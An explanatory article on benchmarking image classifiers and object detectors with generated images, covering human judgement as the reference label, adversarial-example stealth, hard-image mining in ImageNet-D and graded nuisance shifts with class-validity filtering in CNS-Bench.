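# Generated images as tests for object detectors and image classifiers, and human perception as the measure of attack stealth

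## What is a generated test image, and when does a model's answer to it count as an error?

A generated test image is a picture made with an image-generating model to test how a vision model responds to it. Researchers produce thousands of these images, run image classifiers and object detectors on them, and count the errors. A photograph of a stop sign shows a stop sign because one was in front of the camera, but a generated image may not match the text prompt it was made from. Researchers therefore have to establish what the image shows before they can count a model's answer as an error, and in practice they do this by asking people.

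### Classifiers, detectors and text-to-image models

An image classifier assigns an image one label from a fixed list. The most widely used list comes from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs with 1,000 classes, some as narrow as "Chesapeake Bay retriever". The classifier computes a score for every class and gives the highest-scoring class as its answer. An ordinary classifier always gives an answer, even when the object in the picture is not on the list.

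An object detector marks where objects are in an image and gives each one a class and a confidence score. *Domain generalization and synthetic data in object detection* (Hofmeijer, Fokkinga and colleagues, 2026) points out that many methods developed for classifiers are hard to carry over to detectors, partly because detectors have to find objects as well as name them. A detector can propose thousands of candidate objects in a single image, so its user sets a confidence threshold and ignores every candidate below it. With a threshold of 0.5, a candidate stop sign at 0.62 counts as a detection and one at 0.41 does not. If no candidate reaches the threshold, the detector reports nothing.

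A text-to-image model makes a picture from a written prompt. Most of those in this literature are diffusion models. In training, developers add random noise to real images step by step until only noise is left, and a network learns to reverse the steps. To make a new picture, the model starts from pure noise and removes a little at a time. A second model, such as OpenAI's CLIP, relates images to text and lets the prompt guide this process. The finished picture may still not fit the prompt.

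### Why not use photographs?

Researchers generate test images partly because hard photographs take a lot of work to find. In *Natural Adversarial Examples*, Hendrycks, Zhao and colleagues (2019) wanted photographs that classifiers get wrong and people get right. For the class "dragonfly", they downloaded 81,413 pictures from a nature website. Discarding those that a standard classifier handled correctly left 8,925, and filtering for variety among the errors left 1,452, from which they picked 80 by hand. The alternative is to take photographs specifically for the test. ObjectNet, a test set of objects photographed under controlled conditions, needed 5,982 workers, according to *ImageNet-D* (Zhang, Pan and colleagues, 2024).

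Some scenes are also so rare that hardly any photographs of them exist. In *Identification of Systematic Errors of Image Classifiers on Rare Subgroups*, Metzen, Hutmacher and colleagues (2023) search over prompts, each describing a subgroup of a class, for those whose generated images a classifier gets wrong unusually often. Driving is an obvious use for generated images, because collecting real photographs can mean waiting for accidents. *CoLT-Drive* (2026) builds rare road scenes from 29 base scenes and 50 types of obstacle. Five raters scored 250 of the synthetic images from 1 to 5, and 91.2% of the images had a median score of at least 4 for both realism and physical plausibility. This was modestly below the result for real photographs of unusual situations.

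The last reason to test with generated images is control, which is probably the most important reason for anyone who wants to know *why* a model fails. Hofmeijer and colleagues describe synthetic images as a "probe" because the experimenter can change one nuisance, meaning a factor that should not affect the correct label, such as background, material or weather, and see how the model responds. *CNS-Bench* (Dünkel, Jesslen and colleagues, 2025) describes the limits of older sources of test images. Collected photographs are realistic, but they take a lot of labour and usually differ in several ways at once. Artificial blur and noise are easy to add at any strength, but they rarely resemble the changes that occur in the real world. Computer-rendered scenes allow precise control, but they require a 3D model of every class, and snow is very hard to render. A text-to-image model can produce a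 plausible snowy version of almost any object that can be named.

The correct label for a generated image is uncertain. ImageNet-D, for example, uses the category in the prompt as the correct answer, and people then check that the image shows it. Dünkel and colleagues call a generated image out-of-class if it no longer shows its labelled class. If snow completely covers the object, a classifier's failure to name it does not count as an error.

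### The human answer as the reference

Let x be the image, y the intended label (usually the noun in the prompt), f(x) the model's answer, and h(x) the answer people give. For a detector, f(x) = y means that it reports at least one object of class y above the threshold, and h(x) = y means that people say y is in the picture.

Song, Kushman and colleagues (2018), in *Constructing Unrestricted Adversarial Examples with Generative Models*, define an error as any image on which the classifier disagrees with an "oracle" that stands for human judgement. Weissl, Riccio and colleagues (2026), in *HyperNet-Adaptation for Diffusion-Based Test Case Generation*, state the same condition for the test images they generate for classifiers and detectors. An oracle is an idealisation, so each study has to approximate one with actual people. Song and colleagues took the majority vote of five online workers,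 who could also click "N/A" if a picture belonged to no class. Brown, Carlini and colleagues (2018), in *Unrestricted Adversarial Examples*, required unanimity.

The intended label y only fixes which class the question is about. Whether there is an error depends on the other two answers.

| | Model reports y | Model does not report y |
|---|---|---|
| **People see y** | Correct | Missed-object error |
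| **People do not see y** | False-object error | Correct |

Song and colleagues imagine an attacker who manufactures a new stop sign instead of putting stickers on an existing one. The new sign may have a different font and be smaller, as long as people still identify it as a stop sign. If a car's detector does not report it, that is a missed-object error, because people label it a stop sign (h(x) = y) and the detector does not (f(x) ≠ y). If people said it was not a stop sign, the detector would be correct not to report one.

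Sato, Yue and colleagues did the reverse in *Intriguing Properties of Diffusion Models* (2023). For their NDDA dataset, they gave text-to-image models prompts such as "blue stop sign" and "square stop sign", and object detectors still reported stop signs in many of the resulting images. Such a detection is a false-object error, f(x) = y and h(x) ≠ y, only if people say the image does not show a stop sign. If the generator ignored the word "blue" and drew an ordinary red octagon, the detector was right.

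So the same human recognition rate means opposite things in the two designs. If 90% of answers say that the stop sign is there, the images work well as a test for missed objects but mostly fail as a test for false objects. A careless judge who answers "no" every time would hide the model's errors in the first design and add false ones in the second.

A classifier that must always choose a label can miss an object and report an absent one in the same answer, as when it labels a bench "swimming trunks". A detector can make either error without the other, so it matters whether reporting nothing counts as an answer. Brown and colleagues designed a contest in which a model had to label pictures "bird" or "bicycle" or abstain, and only a confident wrong label counted against it. Letting a classifier abstain on a strange picture seems sensible. For a detector in a car, however, reporting nothing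 amounts to reporting a clear road, so the contest's rule cannot simply be applied to detectors.

A more basic objection to using h(x) is that a model can differ from people without making a mistake. Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018) stress this distinction in *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*. If the task were to recognise prime numbers, the right answer would be the mathematically correct one, whatever hurried people said. Elsayed and colleagues concede that object recognition is less clear-cut, and that the true class of a picture of no real object is philosophically difficult to determine. A generated stop sign is such a picture. Human judgement is fallible, but it is the reference because it is hard to say what else could be.

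### How a size limit once did the work of a human check

Early research on deliberately caused errors managed largely without asking people anything. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, coined the term "adversarial example". They started from an image x that a network classified correctly, chose a wrong label l, and searched for the smallest change r that would produce it:

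minimise ‖r‖₂ subject to f(x + r) = l, with every pixel of x + r staying in its valid range.

They could only approximate the solution, but for every image they tried, they found an altered copy that was hard to tell from the original and that the network got wrong. In one set of illustrations, the network labelled every altered copy an ostrich. Many of the altered images also caused errors in networks with other settings or other training data. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014) likewise describes such changes to ImageNet pictures as indistinguishable to the human eye. The standard illustration became a panda that a classifier labels "gibbon" after each pixel is changed by less than one brightness step in an ordinary image file. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) still uses a panda to introduce the subject.

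Most later work fixed a limit ε and allowed any altered image x′ with ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε. The size of the change can be measured as the largest change to any single pixel, the number of changed pixels, or an overall distance. The limit kept the change hard to see and also supplied the label. Szegedy and colleagues assumed that a small change cannot alter what kind of object a picture shows. If somebody has already labelled x "panda", and x′ is nearly the same picture, then h(x′) is also "panda" and nobody needs to label x′. Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) say in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* that researchers settled for the size limit because the broad definition, any input on which model and oracle disagree, depends on the oracle and so proved hard to work with.

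Pixel distance is not a very good substitute for human judgment of how much an image has changed. *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (Gilmer, Adams and colleagues, 2018) points out that shifting a picture sideways by one pixel is a subtle change to a person but usually an enormous one by these measures. Tramèr and colleagues show the opposite failure, in which a small distance hides a change of object. They pasted a pineapple over a goldfinch, and the overall distance was the same as for random noise that left the goldfinch visible. They also turned a handwritten 3 into a 5 by changing 20 pixels. They then tested a digit classifier with a mathematical guarantee that, for 87% of test images, no change within a set limit could alter its correct answer. On digits they had altered within that limit, the classifier agreed with people 60% of the time when a program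 had made the changes and 12% when a person had. The guarantee still held, because the classifier kept its original answer even when the image had become a different digit. These are false-object errors in the terms above, but a benchmark that reuses the original images' labels would score them as successes.

By 2018 some researchers had dropped the limit on the size of the change. Song and colleagues trained a generative model on digits and faces, and searched its output for images that a given classifier got wrong. These images were entirely new, so there was no original x whose label they could inherit, a difficulty that *Adaptive Generation of Unrestricted Adversarial Inputs* (2019) also describes. Song and colleagues therefore paid people to label them. For two classifiers with guarantees against small changes, they generated 1,000 images of each digit, all misclassified by construction.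 People recognised the intended digit in 86.6% of the images for one classifier and 88.8% for the other, but for the digit 1 the figures were only 48.3% and 57.3%. Without the human check, roughly half of the errors counted on that digit would have been bad pictures of a 1.

Others loosened the rules in different ways. Bhattad, Chong and colleagues (2019), in *Unrestricted Adversarial Examples via Semantic Manipulation*, kept the original photograph but repainted large parts of it or gave it new textures. Hendrycks and colleagues collected 7,500 unmodified photographs in a set called ImageNet-A. One standard classifier was about 2% accurate on them, compared with an estimated 90% for the graduate students who assembled the set. A companion set, ImageNet-O, holds 2,000 photographs of things outside the classifier's list of categories that it still labels confidently, so false-object errors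 can occur without a generator or an attacker.

Sato and colleagues point out that experimenters can prompt for a specific subject, such as a stop sign, whereas with natural photographs they have to take whatever errors turn up. An image made from a prompt, however, has no original to compare it with. One could measure the distance between a picture generated from "blue stop sign" and one generated from "stop sign", but the two will normally differ in layout, background and lighting, and the distance would not show whether either picture contains a stop sign.

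### What "stealth" can mean

Limiting how far an image may differ from its original is also meant to keep an attack unnoticed. A generated image has no original, so people have to judge whether the attack is noticeable, too. Studies call this property stealth, but they define it differently.

Stealth can mean that somebody who compares the altered image with the original cannot tell them apart. The panda image is an example of this. Gilmer and colleagues looked for a real system whose attacker would need an invisible change and did not find a compelling one. For example, a person who wants cars to miss a stop sign can knock the sign over instead of altering it invisibly.

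It can also mean that the image looks ordinary, so that a viewer with no original to compare it with has no reason to suspect anything. *SCOOTER* (Fazlija, Zühlke and colleagues, 2025) tests this by asking people to rate how modified each image seems. The average rating for attacked images must lie within a set tolerance of the average for untouched ones. Large changes can pass in principle. Bhattad and colleagues tried to recolour things like umbrellas, which come in any colour, and to leave roads grey, because a freer version of their attack had produced a blue road.

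Stealth can also mean that people do not recognise the target object, which is how Sato and colleagues use the word. They asked judges whether there was a stop sign in the picture and counted a "no" as stealth. A bright blue square with "hello" on it could do very well by this standard while looking extremely odd. Fazlija and colleagues would exclude that image from their test because they leave out images made without an original. They also require that the attacked picture look unmodified and that people give it the same label as before.

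## How is a hard benchmark selected from a pool of generated images?

Classifiers usually recognise ordinary objects in images from text-to-image models, so a random sample of these images is an easy test. Zhang and colleagues therefore built ImageNet-D by what researchers call hard-image mining. They generated a large pool of images, kept those that several classifiers got wrong, and had people check the labels. The error of interest is a classifier's failure to recognise an object that nobody has tried to hide.

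### Earlier ways of making ImageNet harder

ImageNet-C, from 2019, adds blur, noise and other artificial corruptions to ImageNet photographs. Stylized-ImageNet replaces the textures in these photographs but keeps the objects' outlines. ImageNet-9 cuts objects out and pastes them onto other backgrounds, often visibly damaging the objects. ObjectNet uses new photographs instead of edited ones, which requires the labour described earlier.

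In *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020) tested 204 ImageNet classifiers under 213 conditions and found that robustness to artificial changes to images often did not carry over to photographs from new sources. Zhang and colleagues found something similar with the generated images in ImageNet-D. DeepAugment, a training method that distorts the training pictures, lowered a classifier's error score on ImageNet-C from 81.7 to 70.3, but the classifier's accuracy on ImageNet-D fell from 10.2% to 9.4%.

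### Building the pool

Zhang and colleagues paired each of the 113 categories shared by ImageNet and ObjectNet with 547 nuisances from the existing image collection Broden, giving 61,811 combinations. They put each combination into a short prompt for Stable Diffusion, an openly available diffusion model.

| Nuisance | Number | Example prompt | Accuracy of CLIP ViT-L/14 on the pool | Images in the final set |
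|---|---|---|---|---|
| Background | 468 | A backpack in the wheat field | 95.8% | 3,764 |
| Texture | 47 | A knitted backpack | 94.0% | 498 |
| Material | 32 | A backpack made of leather | 93.8% | 573 |

CLIP can classify an image by comparing it with a sentence for each category, such as "A photo of a backpack", and choosing the best match. ViT-L/14, one of its larger versions, scored 74.6% on ImageNet and 66.9% on ObjectNet. The unselected generated images, even with their odd backgrounds, were easier for it than ordinary photographs.

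### Keeping the shared failures

Researchers use surrogate models to select difficult images before testing other models on them. Zhang and colleagues call an image a "shared failure" if several surrogates all give it the wrong label. They hoped that such images would also be hard for other models, and tested this by selecting images with one to eight surrogates. For each number, they measured the accuracy of three models not used in the selection: a smaller CLIP and two chatbots that accept images, LLaVA and MiniGPT-4. Accuracy fell as the number of surrogates rose, but more slowly after the fourth, so they used four. Three were versions of CLIP, including ViT-L/14, and the fourth was ResNet-50, a standard ImageNet classifier.

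An image was kept only if all four surrogate models misclassified it, so all four score zero on the final benchmark by construction. ViT-L/14 was wrong on only 4% to 6% of the pool, so no more than that could be kept. Zhang and colleagues do not give the size of the pool, but they also built a training set of 111,098 generated images that the surrogates had classified correctly. The final 4,835 images are therefore probably about 4% of what they generated, or less.

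### The check by people

Graduate students did the first round of checking. Zhang and colleagues then had workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, evaluate the labels. For a picture labelled "chair", a worker saw a definition of a chair and answered two yes-or-no questions. The first was "Can you recognize the desired object (Chair) in the image?", followed by a warning that its background, material, texture or style might be rare. The second was "Can the object in the image be used as the desired object (Chair)?"

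Zhang and colleagues added the second question because many of the combinations hardly exist in reality, and appearance alone may not settle what such an object is. Their criterion accepts an image if workers recognise the object or if it "can be used functionally" as the labelled category. This rule is generous enough that a block of stone with a flat top might pass as a chair because somebody could sit on it, and a classifier that chose another label would then be counted as wrong. The questions also don't cover whether another label from the list would fit equally well. CLIP ViT-L/14 classified one painted ladle as a mixing bowl, and a worker could agree that the object would serve as a ladle without ruling out that it would also serve as a mixing bowl.

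The workers' attention was easier to check. Each task had up to 20 images, after two practice images with the answers revealed, and it included hidden control items:

- One image clearly showed the desired object, and several models had classified it correctly. A worker who did not answer "yes" failed the check.
- One image showed something else, such as a ladle when the desired object was a chair. Here "yes" was the failing answer.
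- Two images appeared twice, and the worker had to give the same answers both times.

Zhang and colleagues discarded the responses of any worker who failed any of these checks. They collected answers from ten workers per image, and the 679 workers who passed completed 1,540 tasks. They reported 91.09% agreement.

The 91.09% figure applies to a sample of ImageNet-D. Even with 20 images in every task, 1,540 tasks would cover only about 3,000 images if each image got ten answers. So the students seem to have done most of the filtering, and the crowd workers checked a sample of their work. It is also unclear whether 91.09% is a share of answers or a share of images. If it is a share of answers, and about nine in ten workers accepted each image, the labels are probably fine. If it is a share of images, the workers rejected about one image in eleven outright, and a perfect classifier could not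 score much above 91%.

### The scores, and how they have aged

In 2024 tests, the accuracy of ResNet101, a larger relative of ResNet-50, dropped from 67.7% on ImageNet to 12.6% on ImageNet-D. CLIP ViT-B/16, which was not a surrogate, dropped from 68.0% to 21.9%. LLaVA-1.5 and MiniGPT-4 did far better, both at 72.0%.

However, CLIP had to choose from a list of categories, while each chatbot chose between the correct category and the wrong one that CLIP ViT-L/14 scored highest. Guessing would score about 50% on the chatbots' test. A model that could identify 44% of the images and guessed on the rest would score 72%, and the original LLaVA, at 49.7%, performed no better than chance. *Multimodal Large Language Models as Image Classifiers* (2026) finds that the choice of wrong options in such tests substantially affects accuracy. The wrong option here was plausible, but 72% still can't be compared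 directly with 21.9%.

Hardly anyone seems to have published ImageNet-D scores for newer models, and there appear to be none for the leading models of 2025 and 2026. Sahota's tutorial for the software company Voxel51, *AIMv2 Outperforms CLIP on Synthetic Dataset ImageNet-D*, reports 41.9% for AIMv2, a later image model from Apple. Sahota also reran the small CLIP ViT-B/32 and got 25.1%, compared with 21.6% in the original paper, so the set-up can change a score by a few points. Searches for newer results also turn up scores for an unrelated dataset called ImageNet-D, a selection of pictures from the DomainNet collection used in *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (2024).

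The 2024 scores on ImageNet-D probably no longer describe what the best models can do, judging by later results on the mined photographs of ImageNet-A. Hendrycks and colleagues measured about 2% accuracy on those photographs for one standard classifier. *VITRIX-CLIPIN* (2025) lists 77.5% for a CLIP ViT-L/14 that takes slightly larger images, and the documentation of InternVL, another model trained on images and text, gives 83.8%, just above the same model's 83.2% on ordinary ImageNet. The photographs were hard for the classifiers of 2019, but later models had other weaknesses.

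### How much of the fall comes from the mining?

CLIP ViT-L/14 classified about 95% of the pool correctly, but none of the images in ImageNet-D. Both sets come from the same generator and the same kinds of prompt, so the difference is due entirely to which images were selected.

For a model outside the selection, the score on a mined set is a conditional probability:

accuracy on the mined set = P(the new model is right | all surrogates are wrong).

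A new model with 90% accuracy on the pool would also score 90% on the mined set if its errors were independent of the surrogates' errors. A score of 21.9% therefore shows that models tend to fail on the same images. It does not measure how likely a classifier is to fail on a backpack in a wheat field.

As a control, Zhang and colleagues applied the same kind of mining to the original ImageNet photographs and tested the three models on the shared failures.

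| Model | All of ImageNet | Mined ImageNet photographs | ImageNet-D |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-B/16 | 68.0% | 11.1% | 21.9% |
| LLaVA | 79.3% | 41.4% | 49.7% |
| MiniGPT-4 | 88.8% | 65.2% | 72.0% |

Zhang and colleagues reasonably present this as evidence that generated images are about as good as photographs at exposing failures in new models. But the mined photographs were harder for all three models, even though nobody had given them strange backgrounds or materials. Mining alone can therefore lower accuracy as much as ImageNet-D does. The comparison is imperfect because Zhang and colleagues describe no human check of the mined photographs, and ImageNet has label errors that mining would pick up.

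Comparing the unselected pool with a benign set made from plain prompts such as "a backpack" would better measure the effect of the nuisances. Zhang and colleagues do not report such a comparison, and they give pool accuracy only for CLIP ViT-L/14. The missing comparison matters most for classifiers trained only on ImageNet, such as ResNet101. Dünkel and colleagues note that Stable Diffusion's images differ from ImageNet's and that this difference alone significantly lowers classification accuracy. Some of ResNet101's errors could come from this difference, regardless of the background.

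A training experiment by Zhang and colleagues also suggests that familiarity with generated images helps a lot. They gave a small classifier, ResNet18, further training that included the 111,098 *easy* generated images, and its accuracy on ImageNet-D rose from 8.6% to 27.9%. Adding the same number of ImageNet photographs instead raised it only to 10.4%. Familiarity probably doesn't explain the whole gain, because the classifier trained on generated images also did slightly better on ObjectNet's real photographs, with 26.1% against 24.8%.

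The size of the fall is also a poor way to compare models. VGG11, an old classifier, lost 49 points between ImageNet and ImageNet-D, and the newer ViT-B/16 lost 60. VGG11 looks more robust by that measure, but it scored 7.4% on ImageNet-D and ViT-B/16 scored 12.0%. The older model simply had less to lose. Taori and colleagues deal with this by asking whether a model beats what its ordinary accuracy would predict:

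ρ(f) = acc₂(f) − β(acc₁(f)).

Here acc₁ is a model's accuracy on the ordinary test and acc₂ its accuracy on the new one. The function β comes from a curve fitted to many standard models and gives the expected acc₂ for a given acc₁. A positive ρ means the model is more robust than expected. Fitting the curve is awkward for mined sets. Hendrycks and colleagues mined ImageNet-A with ResNet-50 classifiers, and this choice of surrogate bent the curve. Taori and colleagues found a "knee": models weaker than ResNet-50 scored near chance, while the scores of stronger models climbed steeply.

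### Mining also collects bad labels

Mining can select mislabeled images as well as hard ones, because models can share an error through a common weakness or because the label is wrong, and mining does not distinguish between these causes. For example, if Stable Diffusion is prompted for a ladle but generates a bowl, every competent classifier will label the image "bowl". Each of those answers will count as an error, so the image will easily pass the mining step. New models will also be marked wrong on it for the same reason.

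The effect can be large even when bad labels are rare. In an invented example, 2% of a pool of 10,000 generated images have the wrong label, and the surrogates all "fail" on 95% of those and on 4% of the valid images.

- Of the 200 mislabelled images, 190 survive the mining.
- Of the 9,800 valid images, 392 survive.
- The mined set has 582 images, and 190 of them, about 33%, are mislabelled.

If people then catch 90% of the bad ones and wrongly reject none of the good ones, 19 remain among 411 images, or about 5%. In general, with a share m of mislabelled images, failure rates a on mislabelled and b on valid images, and a check that catches a share c, the mislabelled share of the final set is

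m·a·(1 − c) / [m·a·(1 − c) + (1 − m)·b].

As the surrogates get better, b, the rate at which they fail on valid images, falls, and a larger share of the mined set is mislabelled. If they fail on only 1% of valid images instead of 4%, 66% of the mined set is mislabelled before the human check and about 16% after it. A check that was adequate for weak surrogates is therefore inadequate for strong ones. This is why the human step in ImageNet-D matters so much, and why later benchmarks have tried to add automatic filters.

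There is evidence of the same pattern in language research. In *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021) filtered four tests of language understanding by removing the questions that were easy for a given model, and repeated this with 18 different models. Two of the tests included five annotators' separate answers to each question. On those tests, the stronger the filtering model, the less the annotators had agreed on the remaining questions. Phang and colleagues could not tell whether these questions were difficult, ambiguous or mislabelled.

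Filtering also caused problems with model rankings. On one test, most models scored between 80% and 90% before filtering, and none scored above 45% after filtering with a strong model. The filtered scores were so close together that a few questions could reorder the models, and the order changed with the choice of filter. Models also did disproportionately badly when they shared an underlying model with the filter, almost always falling several places.

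In ImageNet-D, that last problem would affect the CLIP family, which supplied three of the four surrogates. CLIP ViT-B/16 still beat ResNet101 by nine points. Its lead might have been larger with other surrogates, but we can't tell without its score on the pool. Phang and colleagues advise against measuring a set's difficulty with the model that filtered it, and recommend testing a wide range of other models.

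### Why mine at all?

Asking ten people about each of more than 100,000 generated images would take over a million answers, nearly all about pictures that every model gets right. Mining reduces the set people have to check to the few thousand images where a model may have made a mistake.

Easy images also make it hard to distinguish between strong models. If two classifiers score 95% and 97% on 1,000 images, they make 50 and 30 errors, and some of those may be label errors. Hendrycks and colleagues also argue that easy tests hide flaws in how models classify images. They cite classifiers that ignore how the parts of an image are arranged but still perform competitively on ImageNet. A classifier that recognises cows by the green pasture around them will still label them correctly if the test images show cows in pastures.

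The failures also transfer to models other than the surrogates. DenseNet161, which was not a surrogate and has a different design from all four of them, scored only 11.9% on ImageNet-D. Hendrycks and colleagues found the same with photographs, where every other family of models they tried also failed on the images that ResNet-50 misclassified. They stressed this because earlier work on text had found that one model's errors did not reliably transfer even to weaker models. Label errors could explain some of the transfer in either set, but probably not most of it, because people had checked both.

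The mined images can also suggest why models fail. When Zhang and colleagues had CLIP retrieve the ImageNet photographs most similar to each ImageNet-D image, the results often shared the image's background, or showed an object associated with that background, instead of showing the same object. This finding is more specific than a low score, and it does not depend on how often such images occur in the pool.

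Zhang and colleagues expect better generators to yield more diverse and more challenging test sets. They may be right, but in *When Pretty Isn't Useful*, Adamkiewicz, Moser and colleagues (2026) generated training sets with text-to-image models released between 2022 and 2025 and found that the newer models produced better-looking images but worse training data. This result may not carry over to test images, which serve a different purpose, but it gives anyone rebuilding ImageNet-D with a newer generator some reason to measure accuracy on the new pool before selecting hard images from it.

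## How can a benchmark change one factor gradually without losing the labelled class?

A text prompt can put a fox in the snow, but it gives little control over how much snow there is. Zhang and colleagues built ImageNet-D from prompts in which a nuisance is either present or absent. Real snow ranges from a few flakes to a drift that hides the animal, and two classifiers that are both accurate in light snow may differ a lot in a blizzard. Dünkel and colleagues made CNS-Bench (Continuous Nuisance Shift Benchmark) to measure such differences. Their main difficulty was that heavier snow is more likely to hide the fox.

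The earlier paper *Control+Shift* describes a way to generate datasets with shifts of varying intensity. Common networks became less accurate as the intensity rose, even when people could hardly see the change.

### Setting the amount of snow

Comparing images generated from "A picture of a fox" and "A picture of a fox in heavy snow" gives only two levels of snow. The second prompt can also change the whole composition, so an error may have nothing to do with snow. Dünkel and colleagues also tried adding the difference between the two prompts' internal representations in growing amounts. This worked for some classes, but for others the layout changed, the snow did not increase steadily, or the images stopped looking realistic. They settled on a method with three parts.

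The first part brings the generated images closer to ImageNet by replacing each class name in the prompt with a new "word" learned for the generator, Stable Diffusion 2.0. The word is a list of numbers that training adjusts to fit ImageNet's photographs of that class. ResNet-50 correctly classified 74% of the images made with these words, compared with 68% for plain class names. The FID, a standard measure of the distance between two sets of images, fell from 33.8 to 27.1, so the learned words closed only part of the gap to ImageNet.

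The second part is a LoRA adapter, a small set of extra weights added to the generator's own:

θ* = θ + s · θ_LoRA.

Here θ stands for the original weights, θ_LoRA for the adapter and s for the scale. At s = 0 the generator is unchanged, and a larger s should give more snow. Training pushes the images of a class c towards images that also fit a second description c₊, such as "fox in heavy snow":

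p_θ*(X|c) ∝ p_θ(X|c) · p_θ(X|c₊)^η,

where X is an image and η a fixed weight. Each combination of class and shift has its own adapter, because snow looks different on a fox and on a fire engine. That meant 1,400 adapters and about 2,000 hours of computing on graphics processors.

Third, Dünkel and colleagues switched the adapter off for the first quarter of the denoising steps. A diffusion model sets a picture's layout in the early steps and most of its appearance later, so with the adapter off early, the same starting noise gives roughly the same fox in the same position at every scale.

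The scale s is a setting of the generator and does not measure the amount of snow. When Dünkel and colleagues raised s by 0.5, CLIP scored the image as a closer match to the description of the shift in 73% of cases. People could clearly identify the shift in 24% of images at s = 1, 49% at 1.5, 76% at 2 and 84% at 2.5. There is also no reason to think that s = 2 is equally severe for snow and for cartoon style. Unlike s, the severity levels for image corruptions in *Assessing Visually-Continuous Corruption Robustness of Neural Networks Relative to Human Performance* (Shen, Hu and colleagues, 2025) are tied to the quality that people perceive.

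### Failure points and changing ranks

With a graded series of images X(s), one can ask when a classifier f first gets the class c wrong. Dünkel and colleagues call this the failure point:

failure point = min{s : f(X(s)) ≠ c}.

If a classifier labels an image correctly at levels 0, 0.5 and 1 but incorrectly at 1.5, its failure point for that image is 1.5, even if it is correct again at 2. The published dataset has six levels from 0 to 2.5, so failure points can be measured only to the nearest half unit.

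The failure points for many images show that errors build up slowly with snow, whereas with cartoon style most occur at about s = 1.5. Dünkel and colleagues suggest that classifiers may be switching to the ImageNet class "comic book" at that point. If so, some of these errors are debatable, since a cartoon fox could well come from a comic book.

They also report a relative corruption error, a measure taken from ImageNet-C:

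CE = Σₛ (E_f(s) − E_f(0)) / Σₛ (E_AlexNet(s) − E_AlexNet(0)).

E(s) is the error rate at scale s. AlexNet, a classifier from 2012, is the reference, so a score of 0.5 means that the model lost half as much accuracy as AlexNet did. The final score is the average over all shifts.

The benchmark has 192,168 images of 100 ImageNet classes under 14 shifts. Eight of the shifts are styles, such as painting or tattoo, and six are weather conditions, such as fog or a sandstorm. Dünkel and colleagues tested more than 40 classifiers, and their main result is that the ranking changes with the shift and its severity. For example, a standard vision transformer (ViT) lost less accuracy than its rivals under a mild painting style and more under a strong one. Their accuracy figures, averaged over all shifts, also show models changing places:

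| Model | s = 0 | s = 1 | s = 1.5 | s = 2 | s = 2.5 | Relative error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt-B | 93% | 92% | 89% | 85% | 79% | 0.686 |
| ResNet-50 | 91% | 89% | 85% | 80% | 72% | 0.945 |
| CLIP ViT-L/14 | 87% | 87% | 86% | 85% | 82% | 0.228 |

ConvNeXt-B, a modern convolutional network, is the most accurate of the three under mild shifts, but CLIP is the most accurate at s = 2.5. Averaged over all six levels, ConvNeXt-B is more accurate, at 89% to CLIP's 86%, but CLIP does much better on relative error. Choosing between them requires knowing how severe the conditions will be.

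Dünkel and colleagues also saw model rankings change under simple contrast changes, so the effect is not limited to generated images. Correcting for each model's ordinary accuracy can also change the ranking. DeiT3, a transformer with a newer training recipe, had a lower relative error than ConvNeXt-B, at 0.610, but ConvNeXt-B did better after the correction. Higher starting accuracy also explained why the larger versions of DeiT3 lost less accuracy than the smaller ones.

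### Filtering out images that lost their class

Without a filter, even a perfect classifier would appear to get worse as s rises. In a sample of snow and cartoon images that Dünkel and colleagues labelled, 2,955 of 2,966 images were clear examples of their class at s = 0.5, but only 2,110 were at s = 2.5. They had generated 420,000 images for the benchmark, too many to check by hand, so they built an automatic filter from four tests:

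- how well the image matches "A picture of a [class]", according to CLIP
- how well it matches "A picture of a [class] in [shift]", according to CLIP
- how similar it is to the unshifted image, according to CLIP
- how similar it is to the unshifted image, according to DINOv2, an image model trained without text or labels.

The filter removes an image when two of the tests flag it. It removes 88% of out-of-class images (the true-positive rate) and 12% of valid images (the false-positive rate). Filtering by CLIP's text match alone removed 90% of out-of-class images and 36% of valid ones.

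An invented example shows how much the second number matters. Suppose 50 of 1,000 generated images are out-of-class. The four-test filter leaves 6 of them among 842 images, and the CLIP filter leaves 5 among 613. Both sets are more than 99% valid, but the CLIP filter removes 228 more valid images, and these are unlikely to be a random selection. For example, a fox half hidden by snow matches the word "fox" less well and is also harder to classify.

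Keeping out-of-class images lowers measured accuracy, while wrongly discarding images the classifier finds hard raises it. Suppose a classifier recognises 760 of the 950 valid images, so its true accuracy is 80%. With no filter it scores 76%, because all 50 out-of-class images count as errors. If the CLIP filter's 342 wrongly discarded images include 120 that the classifier had missed, the classifier is right on 538 of the 613 remaining images and scores 88%. Dünkel and colleagues found this pattern with ResNet-50, whose accuracy was much too low on the unfiltered images and fell too little on the CLIP-filtered ones. The curve for their own filter stayed close to the one for hand-labelled images.

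The benchmark includes only series in which all six images were valid, which left 32,028 of 70,000. The levels are comparable because each contains the same scenes. Filtering this way also favours scenes in which the object remains visible under the heaviest shift, so the benchmark probably understates the effect of heavy snow.

### What the human labellers did

To measure the filter's error rates, Dünkel and colleagues had fourteen graduate students label about 2,700 images, with two students per image. The students chose between "class", "partly class" and "not class". Their instructions were to judge whether the object belonged to the class and to ignore whether the picture looked realistic. For example, a ladybug with the right shape but no black dots was "partly class", and an object unrecognisable as a saxophone was "not class". Labelling for each class began with a real ImageNet photograph,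 and the instructions recommended an image search for unfamiliar objects. An image counted as out-of-class if either student labelled it "not class".

The labels cover only snow and cartoon style, but the filter has to work on 14 shifts. Dünkel and colleagues also seem to have set the filter's thresholds and measured its error rates on the same labelled images, which would make the measured rates somewhat too low.

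A separate user study is better evidence about the finished benchmark. Two people checked each of 300 randomly chosen images, and 3 images were out-of-class. That is 1%, although with so few cases the true rate could plausibly be between about 0.2% and 3%. The figure includes only images that have clearly lost their class, so it would not include a ladybug without dots.

### Circular filtering

A filter is circular when it uses the model under test, or a closely related one, to decide which images are valid. If the benchmark treats a classifier's failure to recognise a fox as proof that the picture shows no fox, it discards the errors it was supposed to find.

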